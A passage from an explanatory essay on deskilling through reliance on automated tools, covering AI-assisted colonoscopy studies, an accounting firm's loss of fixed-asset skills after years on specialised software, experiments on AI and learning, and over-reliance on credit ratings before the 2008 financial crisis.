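The fall may also have been unrelated to the software. On 1 January 2022, early in the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they didn't know why a doctor had ordered the examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

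Doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on (25.3% of procedures) than before they had it (28.4%), though the difference was not statistically significant. If they had only become worse at working without the software, one would expect their rate with it to at least match the old one. A change in the patients would explain lower rates both with and without the software, and so would a general loss of attention that outweighed the software's help.

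The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the unassisted procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. People with unusually high scores in one period often score closer to the average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse.

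The doctors showed no sign of missing more of the advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. They found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before the software was introduced and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the data are also compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

### The Norwegian trial

A larger study of the same question found no significant loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

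The table compares the doctors' unassisted work before and after they used the software. An odds ratio below 1 means they found growths less often afterwards.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted work after exposure | On days when the software was off, while doctors still used it on other days | After the clinics had removed the software |
| Doctors | 19 veterans | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
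| Unassisted procedures | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

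These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from about 28% to about 23%. The trial narrowly excludes the six-point loss that Budzyń and colleagues measured, but it is consistent with a loss of four or five points. The Polish interval includes losses as small as 1.6 points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between the two estimates about 7% of the time.

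Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that it was gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool, which would fit a lapse in attention. Or the Polish doctors may have missed mainly tiny adenomas. The Norwegian study could not have detected such a loss, because its measure excludes polyps under 5 mm.

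The experienced Norwegian doctors may also not have relied on the software enough to become dependent on it. With the software on, they found polyps in 26.7% of procedures, slightly less often than before they had it. Some of the doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues think that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such tools. Doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so we can't learn much from the trial about experienced doctors who rely heavily on the software.

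The inexperienced doctors did rely on the software. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% without it. But the patients in the last phase were older, and older people have more polyps. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the doctors' rate was almost the same as in the first phase. The doctors were also still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their procedures in the first phase and those in the last, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden some loss of skill from using the software. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the estimate for this group is weak.

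Neither study can settle the question for a department that has used the software every day for ten years.

### Criticism and later evidence

The Polish study drew several letters. In one, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this harmless so long as the institution preserves the skills it would need if the tool failed or misled its users. The distinction is sensible, but the Polish data contain no evidence that the doctors got better at anything else.

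Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that the study may understate the problem. In a letter printed beside it, they focus on serrated lesions, which are flat and hard to see. Budzyń and colleagues left these out of their detection rate, but doctors who wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically may be especially likely to miss them. Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that the effect might be larger for such lesions. They described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

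Budzyń and colleagues also describe a possible bias in randomised trials of the software. In many of these trials, the same doctors use it for some patients and not for others. If using the software makes them less careful without it, they will perform worse in the unassisted group than doctors did before the software existed, and the benefit of AI will look larger than it is. The same could be true of MASAI, where the same radiologists read for both groups. Standard double reading might have found more than 5.0 cancers per 1,000 if those radiologists had never worked with AI. There is no evidence that this happened, but the trial could not have detected it.

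A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced the software, and their unassisted detection rate did not fall. Pedersen and colleagues note that the best performers improved, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. But doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, and this could hide a loss in the same way as in Norway.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points to a more worrying result. Doctors found large adenomas more often without the software than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The differences are too large to dismiss as chance. But the study was observational, and an invasive tumour is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp,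 so sicker patients may have been examined without AI more often, even though the two groups looked well matched. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor proxy, because a hospital could raise it by finding more harmless growths while missing more dangerous ones.

### Doctors who learn with the software

The colonoscopy evidence is more encouraging about trainees than about experienced doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 examinations that each of six doctors in Kraków did without AI after training. Three had trained with the software and three without it, and all had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

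The doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues think that doctors learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly by using the software. It marks where to look but leaves the judgement to the trainee, so even its false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to look closely at each one and decide whether it was real.

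The study covered 6,000 patients but compared only three AI-trained doctors with three others. One group may have had more talented people or better mentors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, luck in who was in which group would produce that result one time in 20. The researchers also used existing records and did not randomly assign trainees to a method. The inexperienced Norwegians, who had learned the basics before they got the software, showed no comparable lasting gain.

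Results with the software switched on are more dramatic but give little evidence about learning. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees using the software at a hospital in St. Pölten, Austria, had a detection rate of 42.9%, compared with 21.5% for trainees in the years before the hospital had it. Experts using the software reached 39.8%. The study included few trainee procedures, and the researchers didn't test the trainees without the software afterwards.

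Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI could make it possible to train doctors with less constant supervision. The trainees' scores matched those of experts while the software was running, just as the beginners in the mammography experiment matched the veterans while the AI's suggestions were correct. Reducing supervision because of those scores could be a mistake, since it would cut back the teaching that prepares trainees for when the software is wrong or unavailable.

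All of these doctors used the software for a few years at most, and many of them regularly worked without it during that period. Evidence on the effects of much longer reliance comes from an accounting firm.

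## An accounting firm that could not work without its software

For seven years, accountants at an international firm in Northern Europe used specialised software to account for their clients' buildings, vehicles and machines. When the firm replaced it with a less capable system, the accountants found they could no longer do this work by themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened. It calls the firm AccComp, to keep it anonymous, and the software FAMSyst.

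AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books for other organisations. The researchers found the problem by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing staff about how automation was changing their work and three experienced accountants mentioned struggling to do a task without the old software. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the company that made the software, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

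Nobody had measured the accountants' skill before or after, so the evidence is much less precise than the colonoscopy studies' detection rates, but it covers a much longer period of reliance.

### Two sets of figures for one machine

A company that buys a machine spreads the cost in its books over the years it uses the machine, instead of recording it all in the year it pays. Accountants call each year's share depreciation. In AccComp's country, the rules for company accounts differ from the rules for tax, so the same machine can have two depreciation figures each year.

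Suppose a machine costs €64,000. The company expects to use it for eight years, so it deducts €8,000 a year in its accounts. For tax, a rule might let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year.

| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Difference that year | Accumulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | €4,000 | €12,000 |
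| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

An accountant has to record the difference every year. If she forgets, both depreciation columns are still correct, but after three years the two sets of figures are €13,000 apart, with no explanation in the books. This is easy to sort out for one machine, but much harder for an energy company with many assets bought in different years, some of which it has since sold or scrapped.

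The law also changes often and gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it. Before 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of it by hand because the firm's main system did not meet the national requirements.

### Seven years of correct reports

In 2008 AccComp bought a new accounting system and added FAMSyst to it. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software calculated the depreciation, matched the accounting and tax figures, and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. When the law changed, the vendor updated the software. The reports also came with answers to questions the tax office might ask, and an accountant named Mary (all the names are pseudonyms) recalled copying and pasting them.

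The software worked very well. The tax office had often queried errors and unclear items in the old reports, but now it rarely did. The accountants had more time for other work and liked their jobs better. They were still legally responsible for the reports but began sending them off without checking them. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

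The accountants' trust in the software's figures was reasonable because the software had a long record of being right. A reliabilist would have little to object to in that trust. But the accountants and their managers wrongly assumed that they would always have the software.

### Back to spreadsheets

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to move all accounting into one standard system. It had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing that work in Excel. The managers did not realise how much FAMSyst had been doing, or how much the staff had come to depend on it.

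Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which FAMSyst had always recorded automatically. Amy, another accountant, said they hadn't even known they needed to do it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's vendor, who traced the missing entries and produced correct reports. According to a colleague, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

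Outsiders noticed the error before the firm did, and the accountants couldn't explain their own figures. When Carol, who ran the unit, asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. AccComp had done the task well for years while losing the rest of its institutional competence, and the loss hadn't shown in its results.

Some of the accountants had lost their skill with fixed assets, and others had never fully acquired it. Sue had long experience in the area before the software arrived. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time the firm introduced it. They could handle standard cases but had never learned the finer points, because the software took care of those.

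Poor planning also contributed to the trouble. If the managers had listed everything FAMSyst did before they switched it off, they would probably have found the missing step, however rusty the staff were. Accountants who knew the work would probably have caught the omission despite the poor planning. The case doesn't show how much each problem contributed, but a firm whose staff no longer understand a process will also find it hard to plan how to replace the software that runs it.

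### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues turned the story into a feedback model. It begins with a burdensome task, which workers can lighten in two ways. They can do it attentively until practice makes it easy, which takes a long time, or they can hand it to software, which helps at once. The structure comes from the management writer Peter Senge, who calls it "shifting the burden". Drinking coffee to make up for poor sleep is similar, because the coffee works quickly and makes it less urgent to sleep better.

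Once the accountants relied on the software and nothing went wrong, they became complacent and assumed all was well without checking. They stopped following what happened behind the screen, and they passed the software's output on to the tax office without examining it. They also paid less attention to their own knowledge. Amy often tuned out during internal training, since the software already took the rules into account. As a result, the accountants forgot what they had known and didn't learn what was new. Doing the task by hand would by then have been harder than before, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

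Managers were part of a similar loop. Because the software saved time and the unit performed better, they saw no business case for maintaining skills that nobody seemed to miss. With less pressure from managers to keep up their skills, the accountants became even less attentive. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this loop may be weaker in fields such as medicine, where society expects professionals to stay competent even when their employers want to save time or money.

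The model is plausible, but it gives only the direction of each effect, so a manager can't use it to predict whether skills will last one year or ten. It also rests largely on the memories of four people who had experienced the erosion themselves. Because they knew the outcome, they may have remembered being more careless than they were. The researchers showed the model to four professionals at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but their agreement doesn't test it. One way to test it would be to give accountants a few cases to do by hand every year and see whether those who had stopped checking the software's output got worse fastest.

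### Why explanations and a key user were not enough

FAMSyst provided the explanations that people who worry about black-box software often ask for. An accountant could press F1 to see the steps behind an action, or export a spreadsheet showing how the software had calculated a figure. The software also had a clear manual, and the vendor offered training. The accountants rarely used the explanation function, and John, their team leader, later said that they should have used it more.

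Explanations on request were of little use to the accountants, who had no reason to ask about figures that were right and could not ask about a step they didn't know existed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because people found it reassuring that they were available. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of the software being right all the time.

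AccComp had also appointed a "key user" of FAMSyst, an accountant who attended the vendor's training and passed the knowledge on to colleagues. This was sensible, but the firm only encouraged them to attend outside training, and it never tested what they knew. In the internal sessions, they heard about rules that they then had no occasion to apply. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of teaching without practice.

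The key user was unhappy about the decision to drop FAMSyst and left the firm soon afterwards. The decision therefore deprived AccComp of both the software and the person who best understood what it did. Any institution that relies on a single expert as its backup runs this risk, particularly if the expert's job is built around the tool.

### Learning the work again

The accountants still had access to old client records in FAMSyst, so they exported spreadsheets and tried to work out the method from the results. This was enough for some of the simpler cases. The explanatory material they had neglected for years became useful now that they had questions. They also studied the manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases, sent its accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory, and had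 them write their own manuals.

By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Mary said the process had become clearer and she no longer had to look things up all the time. The accountants had asked for automatic functions in the new system, but the managers had resisted because they thought people should have this knowledge. Later the firm tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, while spreading the knowledge across the team.

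Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no figure for what this cost. AccComp paid for consultants and courses, its staff worked through what John called "excruciating times", and at least one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. But the software had also saved labour and reduced errors for seven years, so AccComp may well have benefited overall. The firm was also fortunate that the vendor was still in business and that the old records could still be opened.

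### Experiments with beginners

Nobody knows how good AccComp's accountants would have been in 2015 if they had spent the previous seven years working by hand. Experiments can make that kind of comparison, but so far they have covered only short periods and mostly involved people who were learning something new.

One of them comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two short programming tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

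The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without AI did not.

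The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical engineer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned by working through these errors. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But if they are right, the engineers who used the assistant missed out on practicing the skill they would need to check its work.

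Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| What the engineers asked the AI to do | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Answer questions at first, then write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Find and fix errors, over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Write code, then help them understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
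| Write code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Answer questions about concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. But these engineers chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also very small. The engineers were earning a flat fee to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it.

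*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which Riva and colleagues cite, reports a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had a plain chat program running on GPT-4, some had a tutor version, and some had only their books and notes. The researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

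| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chat | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, but the students who used it did no better in the exam than those who had only their books.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines why the plain chat did harm. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", which it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the harm to their exam results depended little on how often the chat got the matching practice problem wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students had mainly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, and might tempt students to rely on it more. The students with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have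 revealed the loss, just as asking AccComp's accountants would not have in 2014.

People may score lower without AI partly because they have become used to quick answers and give up sooner. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI at first. After the researchers removed the AI, that group solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions.

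### Customer-service staff during outages

The best evidence that workers can learn from a tool comes from a large American software company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 of its customer-service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat. About 1,600 of them received an AI assistant that suggested replies and technical documents, and they were free to ignore its suggestions. With the assistant, agents solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the weakest agents gained the most.

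The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents' chats were some 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant, whereas agents who had only been leaning on it should have returned to their old speed or slower. The improvement was larger than when the assistant was working, which suggests that the chats during outages were of a different kind. The pattern over time is more convincing, because agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than they had been originally, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster.

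The estimates are noisy, and chat length was the only measure available for outages. An agent might finish sooner by reusing phrases the assistant had suggested, without knowing why they work or when they would be wrong. So the study shows that people kept some of their speed, but not that they understood more. The company's best agents got no faster with the assistant and solved a slightly smaller share of problems. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate replies from the assistant when they could have written better ones. Sue and her experienced colleagues were probably more like these agents than like the beginners.

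### Tools that teach and tools that replace

The customer-service results seem at first to contradict the programming trial. In that trial, the engineers who left the most work to the AI learned the least. But the customer-service agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely kept their gains during outages, while those who often ignored the suggestions kept none.

The difference probably comes from what the person still had to do. An agent read a suggestion, decided whether to send it, and saw within moments how the customer reacted. She did this many times a day, and she also kept practising alone because the assistant offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats. An engineer who pasted in working code could finish without reading it. AccComp's accountants typed in a price and received a completed form, and their only feedback was that the tax office didn't complain.

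The same AI can weaken or strengthen people's skills, depending on what they ask of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which using AI lowered people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students who could use AI while studying did better on a test without it and kept part of that gain a week later. According to the review, which also covers this experiment, the gains went mostly to students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between the engineers.

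FAMSyst could have been used for teaching because it included explanations. An accountant who worked through a few difficult cases herself before looking at its answers might have become very good. But nothing in her job required this, and accepting the report was the quickest way to finish. A firm that wants its staff to learn from a tool has to leave them some of the work and enough time to do it.

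It also has to test them without the tool, because it cannot tell from their output who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions. Users whose practice records fitted a pattern linked to AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those who had reached elite contests. The study attributes this exception to contests that forbid AI, which filter out people who let it do their practice and leave those who learned from it. The data are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. AccComp had no such filter. Its reports looked the same whether or not the accountant who sent them understood the figures, and because the figures were correct, this did no damage until the software was gone. By contrast, investors who relied on credit ratings before the 2008 financial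 crisis were using a model that was already wrong.

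## Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis

In the years before 2008, banks, insurers and pension funds relied on credit ratings of American mortgage securities much as AccComp's accountants relied on their software. But many of the ratings were already wrong when the agencies issued them.

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The top grade, AAA, means that default should be extremely unlikely. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business, and the seller of a bond usually pays for its rating. Investors had decades of experience with the ratings of ordinary companies, and very few companies with the top grade had defaulted. Ratings also save work, because one agency can study a bond on behalf of many possible buyers.

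### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank buys several thousand home loans, pools them and sells claims on the monthly payments. The claims are divided into slices, called tranches. The top slice is paid first, and the bottom slice takes the first losses. If the lower slices make up 20% of the pool, the top slice loses nothing until losses on the whole pool pass 20%. A pool of risky loans can therefore produce a fairly safe top slice.

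The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, traced one mortgage deal in its 2011 report. In 2006 Citigroup pooled 4,499 subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) worth about $947 million. It divided the pool into 19 slices, and more than three-quarters of the money went into slices rated AAA.

To rate such a deal, an agency entered details of each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, into a statistical model that estimated the pool's losses under many economic scenarios. The agency then worked out how large the lower slices had to be to protect a AAA slice. The bank wanted as much AAA as possible, because investors paid most for it, and could adjust the slices to get it. Moody's did not introduce a model built for subprime loans until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime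 securities.

The lower slices were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, banks sold them to a new kind of buyer, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which is a second pool made up of slices from many mortgage pools. The bank cut this pool into slices as well, and the agencies rated about 80% of them AAA, although most of the mortgage slices in the pool had much lower grades. Moody's CDO analysts used the grades their colleagues had given the mortgage slices and did not examine the underlying mortgages, so any errors in the first ratings carried over into the second.

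Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities in those years, while only six private American companies had that grade in early 2010.

### How the grade replaced analysis

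To understand a slice of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), an investor would have had to trace it to perhaps a hundred mortgage pools and then to hundreds of thousands of loans. Most buyers went by its credit rating instead. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies, and that financial institutions bought and sold mortgage securities they had never examined. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention.

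Four of the ten commissioners dissented, as Rusch notes, and the split was partisan. But three of the dissenters joined the majority in blaming buyers for failing to look beyond the ratings, so that criticism came from both sides.

Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) tested whether buyers of mortgage-backed securities looked beyond the credit rating. Buyers who suspect that a security is worse than its grade should demand a higher interest rate. Among slices rated below AAA, those with higher initial rates did perform worse than others with the same grade, which suggests that their buyers had done some analysis of their own. Among AAA slices, the initial rate did not predict which would perform worse. The much larger group of investors who bought these seem either to have done no analysis of their own or to have learned nothing from it.

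Bank regulators used the grades too. Banks must fund part of what they own with their shareholders' money, called capital, to protect depositors from losses. A bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary mortgages. From 2002, it needed only $1.60 to hold $100 of AAA slices of a mortgage pool, so the same capital could support two and a half times as much. Similar rules governed what insurers, money-market funds and many pension funds could buy. For all of these institutions, a AAA grade had legal force as well as being a judgment of risk, and a buyer who disagreed with the grade after doing his own analysis still had to follow the rule.

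### Five loans and the correlation between them

Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), uses five hypothetical mortgages to show how much a rating can depend on one assumption. Each mortgage has a 5% chance of default, and a slice of the pool loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is 0.05 to the fifth power, or one in 3.2 million. If either all the mortgages default or none does, the chance is one in 20. The slice is then 160,000 times as likely to lose money, even though each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default.

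It is reasonable to assume that mortgage defaults are independent if people default because of illness or divorce. The assumption fails when house prices fall across the country, because struggling borrowers everywhere can no longer sell or refinance.

The one-factor Gaussian copula is a standard way to describe the cases in between. It builds on work by Oldřich Vašíček in the 1980s, and David Li made copulas popular in credit markets with a paper in 2000. The agencies built related methods into the software they used for CDOs. The model gives each borrower a score, X:

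X = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Each is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ (rho), which ranges from 0, when the scores are uncorrelated, to 1, when they always move together.

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse, which turns a probability back into a point on the curve. If p is a borrower's chance of default averaged over all states of the economy, the borrower defaults when X falls below Φ⁻¹(p). Once we know M, only Z is still uncertain, and rearranging gives the chance of default in that state of the economy:

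p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ))

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, consider a slump of M = −2. Under the model, a slump at least this severe occurs in about one in 44 draws. The numerator is Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 2√0.3 = −1.645 + 1.095 = −0.55, and the denominator is √0.7 = 0.837. Their ratio is −0.657, and Φ(−0.657) is about 0.26, so about 26% of the loans default in this slump instead of 5%.

Averaging over all states of the economy gives the risk for Silver's slice of five loans at different correlations.

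| Correlation ρ | Chance that all five loans default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,200,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

An analyst who uses 0.1 when the true value is 0.3 underestimates the risk about thirtyfold, and the mistake would not be visible in any single loan's record. The agencies had little evidence for choosing the value because their data came mostly from years of rising house prices. Moody's filled the gaps partly with its analysts' judgement.

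Checking predictions against actual defaults would not have helped much either. With ρ = 0.3, an average economy (M = 0) produces a default rate of only 2.5%, so an auditor who compared this with the predicted 5% would have concluded that the agency was too cautious. A hospital can estimate a diagnostic system's error rate from a few hundred patients because their illnesses are mostly separate events. Mortgage defaults depend partly on the same economy, so a million mortgages in one good year are closer to a single observation of it.

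The formula also shows why CDOs were much more fragile than ordinary mortgage securities. Suppose each default costs half the value of the loan, and a slice takes the pool's losses between 4% and 6%. In an average economy, a large pool loses about 1.2% and the slice is untouched. At M = −2, the pool loses about 13% and the slice is wiped out, though a top slice that takes only losses above 20% is still intact. If a CDO holds a hundred of those 4%-to-6% slices, each from a different pool, and all the pools share the same economy, the slices fail together and the CDO's own AAA slice fails with them. In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford simulated such structures and found that small errors in the inputs did modest damage to the original slices but could ruin the ratings of the CDO slices built from them.

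### Predicted and actual results

According to Silver, S&P estimated that a AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of failing to pay within five years. By S&P's internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate.

Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of structured securities of all kinds in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of those slices had been rated AAA.

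A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money. In a 2018 study of mortgage securities that private firms had issued before the crisis, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that the AAA slices had lost an average of 2.3% of their value by the end of 2013. That is bad for securities that investors treated as almost free of risk, but far from a collapse. For CDOs made from mortgage slices and similar debts, Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimated eventual write-downs of about 65% of the original value. The agencies' models did tolerably well on pools of mortgages but very badly on pools of slices, where errors about correlation do the most harm.

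Even so, the 2.3% figure understates the damage to institutions that owned these securities and had little capital. Banks and funds had borrowed heavily to buy them, often with overnight loans, and lenders who no longer trusted the ratings refused to renew those loans. The lenders couldn't do their own analysis quickly enough, so they treated good and bad slices alike.

### Who had a reason to look

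Financial incentives may have mattered more than the rating model. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed the crisis to what people did and failed to do, not to "computer models gone haywire."

Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest agencies' revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities. In testimony to the subcommittee and later to the commission, Richard Michalek, a former senior credit officer at Moody's, described how the threat of losing business to a competitor weakened the firm's independence (*Statement of Richard Michalek*, 2010). The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that analysts at Moody's and S&P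 knew that lending standards were slipping and risks were rising. It also found that the law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulated the agencies, from examining the substance of their models.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. For 916 CDOs, it compares the share that a leading agency's model supported as AAA with the share the agency approved. The agency often approved more than the model supported, and the quality of the deals did not easily explain the difference. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. In these cases people overrode the algorithm and made the result worse. Dawes, Meehl and Faust had warned that experts find too many exceptions to formulas, and in this case the agency earned more when its analysts made exceptions.

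The banks that assembled the securities also had information about the loans that they chose not to act on. Many of them hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton found that 28% of the loans it reviewed failed to meet the lender's standards and had no other strengths to make up for it. Its clients accepted 39% of those anyway, so about one in nine of the loans Clayton checked entered the pools after being found inadequate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that loan buyers and securitisers had ignored their own due diligence.

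Many buyers also had reasons not to examine the securities. A AAA slice paid slightly more interest than other AAA bonds, satisfied a fund's rules, and let a bank hold less capital. A manager who refused to buy would have had poorer results than his rivals for years before anyone could tell he was right. If he bought and the securities failed, his rivals would have lost money too.

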